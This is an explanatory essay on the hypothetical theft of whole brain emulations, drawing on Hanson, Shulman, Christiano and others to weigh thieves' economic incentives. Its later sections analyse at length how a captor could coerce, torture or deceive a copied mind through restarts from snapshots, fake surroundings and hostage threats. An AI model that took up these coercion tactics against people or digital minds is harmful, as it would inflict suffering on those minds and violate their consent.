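# Theft of copyable minds and security in emulation economies

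## What is an emulation economy, and what does it mean to steal a mind?

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. An emulation would be a file, so a computer could copy it without disturbing the original. An emulation economy is one in which emulations do most of the work. Mind theft is the crime of obtaining or running a copy of an emulation without its consent, whether or not the original is harmed.

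Much of the writing on the subject starts from the work of Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, described how people might make an emulation, which he called an upload. Researchers would first learn to model the brain's small units, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, well enough to capture how each unit's state changes as signals reach it. They would then take a real brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections. Finally, they would run all the unit models together on a computer with some kind of eyes, ears and hands attached, since Hanson thought an upload cut off from the world would probably go mad. If the unit models are good enough, the whole should respond to the world as the original brain did, even if nobody understands how the brain thinks. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new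 kind of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if she understands the language it is written in.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs by any means, and "emulation" for one that matches them because the same internal causes are at work. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it doesn't, so a thief who takes one gets what the person actually knows.

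Real brain emulation is a long way short of this. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution, and that complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapse is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the organ, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. In September 2026 Google Research and the Janelia research campus published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons according to Leong's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (2026). Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. Programmers soon used the map to play video games, but the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*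 (2026) that these were not uploaded flies, because the map gives the number of connections between neurons but leaves out their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of the cells. Stanford scientists plan to spend five years collecting data to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), but its feasibility is still in doubt. Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, argues in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that a human brain will likely run on a computer within a few decades, though not within a few years.

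### Why wages fall towards running cost

Hanson's 1994 essay imagines a contract lawyer who has become an upload. Someone offers to pay for a second copy of her. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy will start from scratch. She doesn't much care whether the world has more of her, so she asks only whether the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether a contract lawyer's wage covers some minimum standard of life. While wages are high, it easily does. The copy could borrow the price of her own hardware and repay it from her earnings. She needs no childhood or law school, so she can start work at once.

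So the lawyer agrees to be copied, and then, for the same reason, agrees again. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage a little, and she stops only when the wage reaches the lowest income she would accept for a copy. Hanson argued that it would hardly matter if most uploads refused to reason this way, as long as the rest were too numerous to conspire to keep wages up. The wage ends near the lowest that any of these lawyers will accept. Many of the others lose their work, and copies of one woman make up a large fraction of all contract lawyers.

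Her tolerance for low pay sets one floor under the wage. Hanson expected that floor to sink, because the uploads who multiply fastest are capable people who value life even when it is hard, and lenders would seek them out. The running cost, which is the cost of renting the hardware, energy and cooling that keep one emulation going, sets a lower floor that no change of attitude can reduce. If c is the running cost and m is the lowest pay that any capable emulation will accept, then, leaving loan repayments aside, copying continues until the wage is near the larger of c and m, and selection pushes m down towards c.

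Suppose an emulation costs $1 an hour to run and a contract lawyer earns $100. Each new copy would bring in $99 an hour after running costs, so investors would have reason to fund copies until most of that gap was gone. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a world of emulations ("ems"), Hanson (2016) estimated that almost all wages would fall to within roughly a factor of four of running cost, which would leave the lawyer with $4 an hour or less. He assumed that somebody has scanned 1,000 humans whose emulations compete for jobs, and that engineers have found 1,000 useful small tweaks to their minds. He also assumed competitive markets, light regulation and artificial intelligence that is still less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. Workers this poor need not be hungry, ill or in pain, since virtual comforts are cheap, but they would have little to spare.

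The factor of four is one economist's estimate, and there is no emulation economy to test it against. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, accepted Hanson's technology for the sake of argument but still complained that the book's reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous" (Econlib, 2016). The direction of the change seems more certain than its size, because it requires only cheap copying, a few willing workers and no one to stop them. Strict limits on copying would invalidate the argument, though Hanson thinks enforcing them worldwide would require strong surveillance.

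### Clans, spurs and snapshots

If copies of one lawyer can fill a whole profession, the economy will contain many copies of few people. Hanson calls all the copies descended from one scanned human a clan, and expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Members of a clan share every memory up to the point where they split, then diverge. A thief who learns something from one member may therefore compromise the rest. Families today have only a mild form of this problem.

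In Hanson's account, spurs do most of the work. A spur is a copy made for a short task, often an hour or so as the spur experiences it, and then ended or retired. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever the worker would have learned from the job is lost. He thinks emulations would regard the end of a spur as a part of themselves that they chose not to remember, rather than as death. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes and questions ("Really?") his claim that erasing all copies of a trained emulation might be a great loss, but that deleting one made a few hours ago is usually "a rather small loss".

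Whether or not emulations would accept this so calmly, routinely making and deleting minds creates an opportunity for theft, because it relies on the people who run the hardware to do the deleting. A dishonest host can steal a spur without breaking into anything, by keeping it when he should have ended it.

Emulations can also be saved as snapshots, stored states from which they can start again. Snapshots would make emulations hard to kill, since a person whose hardware is destroyed in a fire could resume from the latest one. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save one at least every five minutes of subjective time, the time an emulation experiences. He also suggests that they might work 12 hours per subjective day. At that rate, a single worker could produce 144 snapshots in one working day, and any one of them would be enough to restore her or for a thief to steal her mind.

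### Five things a thief can do

Hanson expects that some emulations would let anyone copy and run them. Doing so would not be theft, because theft requires a lack of consent. People tend to use "theft" for five different acts done without consent, and it helps to distinguish them.

Stealing a mind begins with copying it. A thief might read the mind out of its hardware, take a snapshot from an archive, or intercept an emulation as it is sent over a communication line. Until someone runs it, the stolen file has no experiences, just like the snapshots in its owner's archive, and a thief could keep it for decades without anyone suffering.

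Running the stolen file creates a person, called an illicit copy. She remembers her life up to the snapshot, expects to continue it, and finds herself on a stranger's machine. The thief has wronged both the original, who never agreed to this, and the copy, who has to live through it. He can also run the same file on as many machines as he can pay for.

Rewinding means returning an emulation to an earlier snapshot, so that it forgets everything since. In a 1994 essay, Hanson mentioned the idea in passing. He wrote that crude changes to a mind, by the equivalent of drugs or even torture, might work faster when combined with "the ability to rerun experiments from identical starting points", but added that he did not advocate this. A rewound captive can't learn from what happened to her or recognize when her captor repeats a mistake, because she doesn't remember any of it.

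A thief could probably alter a stolen mind only crudely. Hanson assumes that brains remain poorly understood, so engineers can make a limited set of tweaks but cannot usefully redesign a person. In his scenario, a thief could do the equivalent of drugging a captive but could not rewrite her into a willing servant. Better brain science would change this. Of the things a thief might do with a stolen mind, altering it is the one whose danger depends most on Hanson's assumption.

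Reading the contents of a stolen mind may well be hard, for the same reason that altering them is. Emulations can be made without anyone knowing how a brain stores memories, so a thief could hold the complete file, with all the memories in it, and have no idea where to look for a password. Hanson thinks that emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activity, but only while those minds are running. At least at first, a thief who wanted a secret would probably have to start the copy and get her to tell him.

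Of these acts, only copying and running a mind without consent count as mind theft by the definition at the start. Anyone who controls the hardware can rewind, alter or read a mind, including an employer with a lawful copy.

### Unlike a stolen car, unlike a kidnapping

A thief can steal a mind by copying it, which leaves the original in place. The victim may never find out, whereas the owner of a stolen car notices that it is gone and is more or less whole again if the police bring it back. Even if the victim of mind theft does find out, the thief can't undo the harm by handing over the file or deleting it in front of her, because she can't tell whether he kept another copy. Software piracy and leaked medical records present the same problem, but a copied mind, unlike a program or a record, has interests of its own.

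Mind theft has a victim, as kidnapping does, but the two crimes differ in most other ways. When someone is kidnapped, other people notice she is missing and raise the alarm. After a mind theft, the original is still at home with her family, so nobody misses her. The only person who might know about the crime is the illicit copy, and she is in no position to tell anyone. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that somebody could even torture an upload without leaving any direct physical evidence. A kidnapping also ends when the victim is freed, whereas rescuing one illicit copy does not free any others. The rescued copy is then in an odd position, because the home and marriage she remembers as hers belong to the original, who never left them.

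In the same essay, Hanson compared uploads with other software and warned that an upload who loses even one copy to pirates "might end up with millions of ...". He expected this risk to make uploads somewhat paranoid, and briefly suggested physical and cryptographic defences. The warning and the fall in wages both depend on the fact that a trained mind stored as a file can be copied without further training. Hanson did not explain how he arrived at "millions", and the thief would have to pay for hardware and power for each copy. By the time of *The Age of Em*, he thought low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves, which makes theft on the largest scale harder to explain by greed alone.

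The book lists four things that most emulations would fear from mind theft: torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. Training the first copy of a skilled worker is one such investment, and Hanson's 1994 essay suggests recovering the money as software companies do, by charging well above what one more copy costs. A pirate who never paid for the training can undercut that price.

Two of the four fears depend on whether emulations can feel. If they feel nothing, torturing or enslaving one harms nobody inside the machine, however convincingly it begs. Caplan's first complaint about the book was that Hanson only pretends to avoid this kind of question in the philosophy of mind. Hanson's answer in 1994 was that an upload must act just as if it feels, and that many people would therefore believe that it does. That answer predicts what people will believe but leaves open whether they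 would be right. The other two fears remain either way, because a stolen copy that felt nothing would still know the original's passwords and could still do her job for less money.

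## What would a stolen copy be worth to a thief?

Two of the main writers on emulations seem to disagree about how tempting mind theft would be. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) argued that the incentives for piracy would be "unprecedently great", because emulation labour would make up a far larger share of business costs than any software does today. Hanson thinks low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. Shulman also expects competition to push wages down to running cost, so they can't be disagreeing about wages.

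To illustrate Shulman's point, suppose a firm spends 2 of every 100 on software and 60 on emulation labour (invented figures). Pirating all its software would save it at most 2. Pirating its workers would save less than the full 60, because a stolen mind still needs hardware, energy and cooling, whereas a pirated spreadsheet costs almost nothing to run. The firm would avoid only the part of the price above running cost. If it had been paying 1.1 times running cost, about 54.5 of the 60 went on running the workers, so stealing them would save about 5.5, provided they worked as hard as before. If it had been paying three times running cost, it would save 40. The value of a stolen copy therefore depends on how far a mind's price exceeds its running cost and on how well the stolen mind works.

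### Why cheap workers make poor slaves

Hanson made his argument in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias that quotes the economist Paul Krugman. Krugman pointed out that enslaving a man makes no sense unless a free man's wage is well above the cost of feeding, housing and clothing him. He wrote that serfdom had withered away by 1300 in a crowded Europe where labour was cheap. Russian serfdom dates mainly from the 16th century, when gunpowder had opened the steppes to settlement. Land was suddenly plentiful and workers were scarce, so landowners would have had to pay more if the ruling class had not bound the peasants to the land.

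Hanson applied this to emulations that cost $10 a year and could earn $100. He argued that many people would be tempted to copy someone onto a secret computer and torture her into working, and that nobody could easily catch them without continually inspecting every object that might house a computer. He concluded that a minimum wage for emulations would make slavery more tempting, and that letting wages fall to near subsistence would be a more robust solution, though it would work by leaving free workers with little more than it costs to keep a slave.

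The history supports this only loosely. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Bradley Hansen (2016) found mistakes in Hanson's review of the economics of slavery, *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias. Hanson had put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, but the share ranged from at least 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. Hanson had also suggested that failures in credit markets might explain why owners didn't turn their slaves into debtors, but historians have described well-developed credit markets for buying slaves. These mistakes don't refute the comparison between a wage and the cost of a worker's keep, but they are a reason not to rely on historical parallels to estimate what an unwilling emulation would earn.

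### Which minds are worth stealing

Suppose, for illustration, that running a copy costs 1 an hour and that an unwilling copy produces 70% of what a willing one would. If an hour of a willing copy's work sells for p, an hour of the stolen copy's work brings in 0.7p, and the thief gains 0.7p − 1 before the cost of hiding the copy.

| Price of a willing worker's hour | What the captive's hour brings in | Thief's gain per hour, before hiding costs |
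|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (common worker) | 0.77 | −0.23 |
| 1.43 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 (rare, trained worker) | 2.10 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 2.80 | 1.80 |

A thief who steals the common worker loses 0.23 on every hour he runs her, and running more copies multiplies the loss. The rare worker earns him 1.1 an hour. He breaks even when a normal hour of work sells for 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43. The same figure applies to an employer considering captives, because he would need 1.43 hours of hardware to get one normal hour of work from them. He would do better to hire any willing worker who charged less than 1.43.

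The rare worker's price would soon fall below 3 once thieves began selling her labour. Each new thief would add to the supply and lower the price, and at 1.43 there would be no gain left. A thief with the only stolen copy would stop adding to the supply well before the price fell that far. He would also have to guard the file as carefully as its owner did, because anyone who copied it from him would become a competitor.

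So both claims can be true, but of different minds. Shulman was writing about emulations that somebody had spent a lot of money improving and wanted to sell above running cost, while Hanson was writing about the typical worker in a crowded market.

Hanson's argument is weaker than it looks, though. His estimate for wages ranges up to about four times running cost, and at that level theft would pay unless the captive produced less than a quarter of normal output. Low wages protect a worker only near the bottom of that range. Wages will also take time to fall, and will still be close to what humans earn when the first emulations start work. The contract lawyer who costs $1 an hour to run and earns $100 would bring a thief $69 an hour at 70% output. Hanson's 1994 warning about millions of illicit copies seems most plausible in those early years, when people would also have the least experience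 of guarding against them.

### How well would a captive work?

The 70% is a guess, and the true figure matters a lot. In his review of slavery, Hanson distinguishes jobs that owners could run by force, such as rowing a galley, digging silver or picking cotton, from jobs that need judgement and attention and give the worker chances for sabotage. For the second kind, owners usually gave slaves more discretion and let them keep some income. He thinks most emulation jobs would be of the second kind. The rare specialist's job almost certainly is, so the minds most worth stealing may also be the hardest to force to work. But at a price of 3, her output would have to fall below a third of normal before the thief lost money on her.

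Caplan is more confident that force would work. He suggested that employers could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see what they can achieve, and punish any later copy that does worse. Peter McCluskey, a reader, replied under the post that an owner who checked once a day would leave fast emulations unsupervised for three or four subjective years, about as long as the longest sea voyages of past centuries. The thief could appoint emulated overseers who run at the same speed, but they need hardware too. One overseer for every ten captives adds 0.1 to the hourly cost of each captive and raises the break-even price to 1.57.

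When margins are thin, small costs determine whether slavery is profitable. A reader of Hanson's review on Overcoming Bias pointed out that if workers earn only 0.1% more than subsistence, monitoring that costs 0.1% uses up the whole surplus, and that even a slight customer preference for free labour would then make slavery the less profitable option. That preference matters only if customers can tell slaves from free workers. Hanson expects that emulations can usually verify whom they are dealing with, so a thief would have trouble hiring out a stolen lawyer to meet clients. He could more easily sell a program or a design that doesn't show who made it.

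A thief might get more work from a stolen emulation by repeatedly copying and deleting it. Shulman described saving an emulation at peak productivity, starting a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and deleting the copy afterwards. He estimated that this might multiply output severalfold, and noted that workers who care about their own survival would prefer to escape. A thief doesn't need their agreement, but lawful firms would do the same with willing spurs (copies made for short tasks), so most of the saving would already be reflected in the price the thief has to match.

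The example also assumes that the thief pays for his computers. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, judged that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, and more likely to destabilize world politics if computing time is easy to steal. If the thief's hardware is free, even the common worker earns him 0.77 an hour. He could make 1.1 by running a copy of himself at the same job, if he has the skill, or about 1 by renting out the machine, if he can find a customer who doesn't check who owns it. A thief with neither option would profit from the stolen worker, so her low wages would no longer protect her from theft.

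### Stealing the training

Why would anyone's labour still sell for three times running cost, if copying is so cheap? Hanson gave most of the answer in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview. The wage for a job has to cover the hardware and a share of the training bill, which all the trained copies split between them. It also has to include any extra reward needed to draw a second capable emulation into the same line of work. In hourly terms, and leaving out the last part:

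price = running cost + (total training cost ÷ total hours that the trained copies sell)

Training might be expensive because it includes the cost of training copies that are then discarded. Shulman imagined teaching thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, using the best performers as the template for the next round, and deleting the rest. Suppose a clan trains 2,000 copies for 1,000 hours each and keeps only the best one. If running a copy costs 1 an hour, the training costs 2 million. If the clan then sells a million hours of the winner's work, it has to charge 3 an hour, 1 to cover the running cost and 2 to recover the training cost, before interest.

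If the market wanted a billion hours of the same work, training would add only 0.002 to the price. So a skill that a billion copies can share is hardly worth stealing, however much it cost to produce. The valuable targets are specialists whose training was expensive and whose market is small.

A pirate has no training to pay for. Once stolen copies of the specialist are on sale, the clan can still drive the pirates out by charging 1.42 an hour, because its willing workers cost 1 an hour and the same output from stolen copies costs 1.43. But at that price its million hours bring in only 420,000 above running costs, against the 2 million it spent on training. The clan will keep selling, since the training money is already spent and any price above 1 is better than nothing. Although the original keeps her skills, the clan can't recover the cost of training her, so it won't pay to train the next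 specialist.

Clans that expect theft may give up on such training before any theft occurs. In the example, piracy holds the price to about 1.43, so a skill isn't worth teaching if it needs more than 0.43 an hour to repay its training. Higher costs for the thief raise that limit. If he must spend 0.5 an hour hiding each captive, his break-even price rises to about 2.14, and at 1.1 an hour stealing the specialist is no longer profitable.

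Shulman noted that clans face a version of this problem even without thieves, because an improved emulation that copied itself as fast as it could would drive its own wage down to subsistence. Hanson suggested in 1994 that a family of copies might decide centrally how many to make. Shulman thought that a superorganism, his term for a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, could limit its copying this way without help from the courts. This would not stop a thief who already had the file from making more copies, though a copy with that kind of loyalty might refuse to work for him.

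A stolen skill might also go out of date. Hanson expects the economy to double every month or so. He thinks a typical emulation would run at about a thousand times human speed, and that anyone slower would see her job change before her career was over. If a thief could afford only slow hardware, the work might change before his captive had earned him much.

### Secrets, ransom and revenge

Thieves have many reasons to steal a mind besides what it can earn, and the most obvious is what it knows. If a copy knows a secret worth 50,000 and a thief needs 1,000 hours to extract it, he spends 1,000 on hardware, and he doesn't care whether she is a surgeon or a cleaner. He may not even need the clan member who uses the secret, since any member who remembers it will do.

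A thief could also demand a ransom for a copy that is no use as a worker. Hanson's review lists ransom among the ways that captors have profited from slaves, by selling control back to the slaves or their associates. Ransom would work less well with a file, since the buyer can't tell whether the thief has kept another copy. The buyer might still pay the thief each month to leave the copy switched off, although she can't check that either. Even a poorly paid worker might be worth ransoming, because Hanson expects clans to pool their finances, so she may have rich relatives who share most of her memories and don't want to see her hurt.

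The thief might not have to run the copy to benefit from it. In the io9 interview, Hanson said that even a credible threat to steal and torture a copy could give someone great power. A judge would find it hard to ignore someone who merely claimed to hold the judge's snapshot if judges knew that such thefts happen and usually go unnoticed.

Some thieves would want a copy so that they could make her suffer. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) borrows a definition on which one person is vulnerable to another if she needs something to flourish, can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. A stolen copy fits this definition because her captor controls whether she runs at all. Chomanski imagines a world of thoroughly unjust people, many of whom mainly want to inflict suffering, and argues that nobody there should create a person this vulnerable. He doesn't think the real world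 is like that, but even a few such people in a large population could cause a lot of suffering, since each could run many copies.

Cheaper computing makes things easier for thieves who want to hurt a copy. When running costs fall, wages fall too and slaves become less profitable, but making a copy suffer for an hour also costs less. A jealous former husband needs only enough money to pay for his victim's hardware, because she doesn't have to earn her keep. Some captors might even think they were doing right. In a comment on Caplan's post, Jan Mikkelsen imagined a religion that acquires a copy of someone it considers a sinner and tortures it endlessly to make sure that the person goes to hell. Hanson's argument about wages doesn't apply to any of these captors.

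Sabotage is the last motive, and it might be the cheapest to act on. Hanson mentioned in the interview that a thief could enslave a copy to compete with the original. A business rival could do this at a loss if harming the original mattered more to him than the money. He could also publish the file, which would leave him with no running costs to pay and no captive to hide. Other people's piracy would then push her price down towards 1.43, and her clan would lose most of what it had spent on training her.

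### Minds that anyone may copy

Some emulations might publish the file themselves. Hanson calls them "open source ems" and expects them to be ready to do any task. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (LoadBear, 2015), a piece of fiction, gives one reason someone might agree to this. LoadBear, which is also the author's pen name, is a man whose brain is frozen in 2028 and scanned in 2037. He lets anyone download and run the result because he wants to survive, and more backups make it less likely that somebody will delete them all.

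He does set terms. Whoever starts a copy may charge the copy for the cost of creating him, but must either give him a reasonable chance to pay off the debt or free him. Nobody may torture him, or edit or rewind him without his consent. He must be able to contact at least one outside party from a list that includes the government of Canada. Running him in breach of these terms would still be mind theft, since he never agreed to it.

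Openness removes the fear of lost investments more completely than it removes the other three fears Hanson lists (torture, slavery and exposed secrets). A pirate can't undercut someone who charges nothing for copies of herself. But nobody can recover the cost of training her either, so open minds would probably be unskilled unless a charity or a government paid for the training. LoadBear releases himself as he was when he died, able to work as a receptionist or a call screener, and leaves users to train him further.

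Slavery becomes less likely, but remains possible, if anyone can run a willing copy for little more than the cost of the hardware. A captive who produces 70% as much is then a bad bargain, except for jobs that the willing copy would refuse. Openly available minds might also protect other people a little, because a thief who wants an ordinary receptionist can download one legally.

Openness doesn't protect secrets, because releasing the file gives them to everybody. An emulation can change her passwords before she releases it, and LoadBear's passwords would be at least nine years old when his scan was made. But she can't change what her friends told her in confidence, and they never agreed to its publication.

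Offering a copy for download doesn't remove the danger of torture either, and may increase it, since a sadist no longer has to break in anywhere to get a victim. LoadBear's FAQ acknowledges that, in theory, someone could ignore the terms and start as many copies as they liked. But it says they would have to pay for the processing, a copy denied outside contact would have no reason to cooperate, and keeping the secret would eventually mean deleting the copy, which might bring a murder charge. The first two obstacles might discourage someone who wants LoadBear to work for them, but a sadist doesn't need his cooperation and may be willing to pay for the processing.

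## How could a copied mind be questioned or coerced?

A thief who steals a mind for its secrets will probably have to question the copy, because he can't search the file for them. An ordinary prisoner remembers what an interrogator has already tried, so a clumsy threat makes her more resistant, and a trick she sees through puts her on guard against others. If she is an emulation, he can restore her after each failure to a snapshot taken before the questioning began, and she won't remember the earlier attempts.

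### Trying again from the same snapshot

In *Secure homes for digital people*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano imagined living as software in a virtual home that outsiders can't tamper with. He could choose how to hear from visitors, retreat from anything unpleasant, and pause himself for as long as he liked. But an attacker could still save a snapshot of him and expose it to "a billion different inputs" until he responded in the desired way. Christiano might be cautious in nearly all of these conversations, but the attacker needs only one in which he is less careful, and can escalate from there. He might also have told outsiders things he no longer remembers telling them, or they might persuade him to hand over his own code. Christiano argued that software alone, on an ordinary computer, cannot prevent these attacks.

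To illustrate, suppose each attempt differs a little from the others and works with probability 0.001, independently of the rest. Then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each attempt to get a secret from a captive copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 63% for 1,000 attempts and more than 99% for 5,000. If each attempt lasts an hour and running the copy costs one unit of money an hour, 5,000 attempts cost 5,000 units, which is a good investment if the secret is worth 50,000. Most thieves couldn't afford a billion hour-long attempts, but a billion one-second inputs would cost only about 278,000 units. A copy running at a thousand times human speed would get through 5,000 hours of questioning in five hours.

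A captor can extract a secret from a copied mind in far fewer attempts if he saves a new snapshot whenever she concedes something. Suppose she will give up the secret only after making three concessions, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any attempt. If he had to start from the beginning each time, he would need about a million attempts on average. With the snapshots, he needs about 100 attempts for each concession, or 300 in all. The copy he questions in the last stage remembers making two concessions but none of the failed attempts.

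If emulations can feel, 5,000 painful, hour-long attempts that fail still cause 5,000 hours of pain, even though the copy who finally talks may remember only one polite conversation. Hanson expects emulations to regard the end of a spur (a short-lived copy made for a task) as something they chose not to remember, but a captive has not made that choice.

### When the attempts are not independent

The 99% figure assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, which is doubtful because every attempt starts from the same mind. If she doesn't know the secret, or would die before revealing it, the five-thousandth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first.

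Suppose the captor thinks there is a 10% chance that his methods can break her, in which case each attempt works with probability 0.01. Otherwise, no attempt will work. His first attempt still has a 0.001 chance of success, as before. But after 1,000 attempts his chance of having succeeded is about 10% rather than 63%, and after 5,000 it is still about 10%. Attempts beyond the first few hundred mostly confirm that she won't talk.

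The captor can also run out of promising approaches. A digital emulation that starts from the same snapshot and receives exactly the same inputs, including any random numbers, will do the same thing every time, so he has to change something on each attempt. A trivial change, such as a different wall colour, probably won't persuade her to betray her family.

Other kinds of dependence between attempts help the captor. He remembers every attempt, so he can drop the approaches that annoyed her and improve the ones that nearly worked. If he has stolen all 144 snapshots from one of her 12-hour working days, he can also look for a version of her who is tired, or who has just had good news and feels like talking. Nobody has data on how these effects would balance. The arithmetic supports the claim that being careful nearly all the time won't save her if he has a varied supply of approaches and she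 is vulnerable to any of them. It doesn't support the stronger claim that he is nearly certain to succeed.

### Pain, false surroundings and hostages

Giving an emulation a virtual body already requires knowing which signals carry touch and pain, so hurting one takes little additional neuroscience. Hanson warned in 1994 that torture would leave no direct physical evidence, while explaining why uploads might need better ways to trust each other. A captor who restores an earlier snapshot also removes the victim's memory of the torture.

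An employer could start a second copy of a worker on another machine and interrogate the copy overnight without interrupting the original worker's day. The original would have no injuries or missing hours, and she could truthfully tell an inspector that her employer treats her well. To discover the interrogation, the inspector would need records from the other machine, which belongs to the employer. An honest employer would find it just as hard to disprove a false accusation.

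Pain is more useful for forcing actions than for extracting facts. In his review of slavery on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that owners usually threatened pain to force specific actions that slaves disliked. An owner can see whether a slave has picked the cotton, but a captor who demands an accomplice's name can't see whether the answer is right. A captive in pain has a strong reason to give a name even if it is false.

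A captor might do better if the copied mind never learns that she is a captive. He controls everything she sees and hears, so he can start her in a copy of her own office, where a colleague asks her to log in to an account. She types the password because she does so every morning. He needs to know a lot about her life to do this, but almost nothing about her brain. Hanson expects emulations to be able to verify whom they are dealing with, but any check she couldn't do in her head would run on the captor's machine, where he could fake the result.

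Hanson thinks intelligent characters will usually cost too much for virtual worlds, because each would presumably need about as much hardware as another emulation. An office with five convincing colleagues would cost the captor 6 an hour instead of 1. That is too much for a worker's evening entertainment, but running the office for 5,000 hours would cost 30,000, which is still less than the secret is worth. The captor could also save money on actors by using more copies of the captive. If he tells two copies that they are spurs working on the same job, neither has to pretend, and they may discuss the secret freely because each thinks the other is entitled to know it.

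A captor who deceives a copied person with a simulated setting doesn't have to get the details right the first time. If she notices that the coffee tastes wrong or that a colleague has forgotten his daughter's name, the captor can correct the mistake and restart her. Each objection helps him improve the deception for the next copy, who won't remember the earlier attempts.

The short story "Lena", by the British programmer Sam Hughes under his pen name qntm, is written as an encyclopedia entry about the first digital snapshot of a human brain. As fiction, it isn't evidence of how emulations would behave, but it illustrates how someone might manage a copied worker without consent. The people who run the snapshot have found that the copied man works best if they tell him it is 2033. An earlier date makes him suspicious of how advanced his surroundings are, and a much later one makes him ask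 awkward questions about what he has missed. They learned this by starting him many times, without needing to understand his brain.

A captor can also coerce one copy by threatening another. He might tell the captive that he will hurt her double unless she talks, or tell the original that he will hurt the captive. Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people today trust families or identical twins, which suggests that many would care about harm to their copies. But the person he threatens can't easily check that the hostage exists. In Greg Egan's story "A Kidnapping", a man pays a ransom for a digital copy of his wife, who has never had her brain scanned. The kidnappers built the copy from his memories of her.

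A clan could teach its members never to give in to threats against hostages. If they all obeyed, a captor would gain nothing from harming hostages unless he enjoyed it. But he can run thousands of copies from the same snapshot and make the same threat to each, and he needs only one to give in.

### Reading thoughts

A captor would need to know more about a mind to read it directly than to lie to it. In Hanson's method, two emulations put matching brain areas into matching states, so the captor would have to know which areas correspond. He wouldn't need to work out what the activity means, because the brain of the emulation doing the reading would interpret it. The method should work best between copies of the same person, whose brains are nearly identical. The captor would then need one copy of the captive to spy on another, either willingly or because he had tricked it.

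A thief who can read only a copied mind's surface thoughts may still learn its secrets. If the thief asks for a password, the copy may think of it even while refusing to say it. But the thief would not learn anything the copy wasn't thinking about, including anything it had trained itself not to bring to mind.

In *Can we read minds by imaging brains?*, Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs ask what conditions today's brain-scanning methods must meet to count as mind reading, and develop a metric for judging them. A captor with an emulation would avoid one obstacle that scanners face, because he could record the state of every simulated unit as often as he liked. He would still have to work out how those states relate to what the emulated person believes or intends. For example, he might learn that she recognizes a face without learning where she last saw it.

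Repetition could make up for some of the captor's ignorance. He could ask thousands of questions to which he already knows the answers, record what her brain does when she lies, and use a statistical program to look for a pattern. That would give him a lie detector for her brain without any theory of how brains deceive. He could also try crude changes to her mind, keeping any that made her more talkative and restoring the snapshot after any that didn't. Hanson assumes that engineers can make only a limited set of useful tweaks, but a captor might need only one. So a poor understanding of the brain protects her memories from a direct search, but protects her less from repeated trial and error.

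### Can the captor use what he gets?

An answer doesn't help the captor unless he can tell that it is true. Suppose each of 5,000 attempts has a 0.001 chance of producing a true answer and a 0.01 chance of producing a convincing lie. He can expect about 5 true answers and 50 false ones. If he wants a password, he can try them all, unless the account locks after a few wrong guesses. If he wants to know whether the copy's employer plans to sell a factory, he may have no way to tell which answers are true.

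Police often question suspects separately to see whether their stories agree. This works less well on copies from the same snapshot, because they will all give the same cover story if the person prepared it before the snapshot was taken. Agreement would tell an interrogator more if it came from copies of different people who knew the same facts.

Some secrets also expire. If a clan changes its passwords every day, a snapshot from last week contains only old ones. The clan has to change them regularly because it may never discover a theft. Even daily changes may be too slow, since one machine running a captive at a thousand times human speed can fit 24,000 hours of questioning into a day. The clan could change its passwords every few minutes, but other secrets can't be changed, such as who the captive's first husband was, what a client confessed to her or how an unpatented machine works.

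Other secrets can be divided. Three people might each hold one part of a key, with all three parts needed to use it. If a thief has a 10% chance of getting the part held by each person he steals, and the chances are independent, stealing all three gives him a 0.1% chance of getting the whole key. But if all three belong to one clan, whatever persuaded the first will probably persuade the others, and his chance may be close to 10%. A clan that wants this protection has to trust outsiders with some of its secrets.

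Forcing a copy to work is different from questioning it, because the captor needs the copy to do something well for hours at a time. Hanson argued in *My Caplan Turing Test*, on Overcoming Bias, that firms find it hard to motivate workers and measure their performance. He concluded from the literature on slavery that owners of slaves in complex jobs would not have earned much more by treating them more harshly.

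Caplan replied in *Robin's Turing Test* on Bet On It that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources frightening them. Owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers", and he thinks emulation would achieve the same result faster. According to *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, his case relies partly on humans initially controlling which brains they copy and the circumstances in which the copies wake up. Hanson rejected the conclusion that all emulations would be slaves so docile that they lacked human-like personalities.

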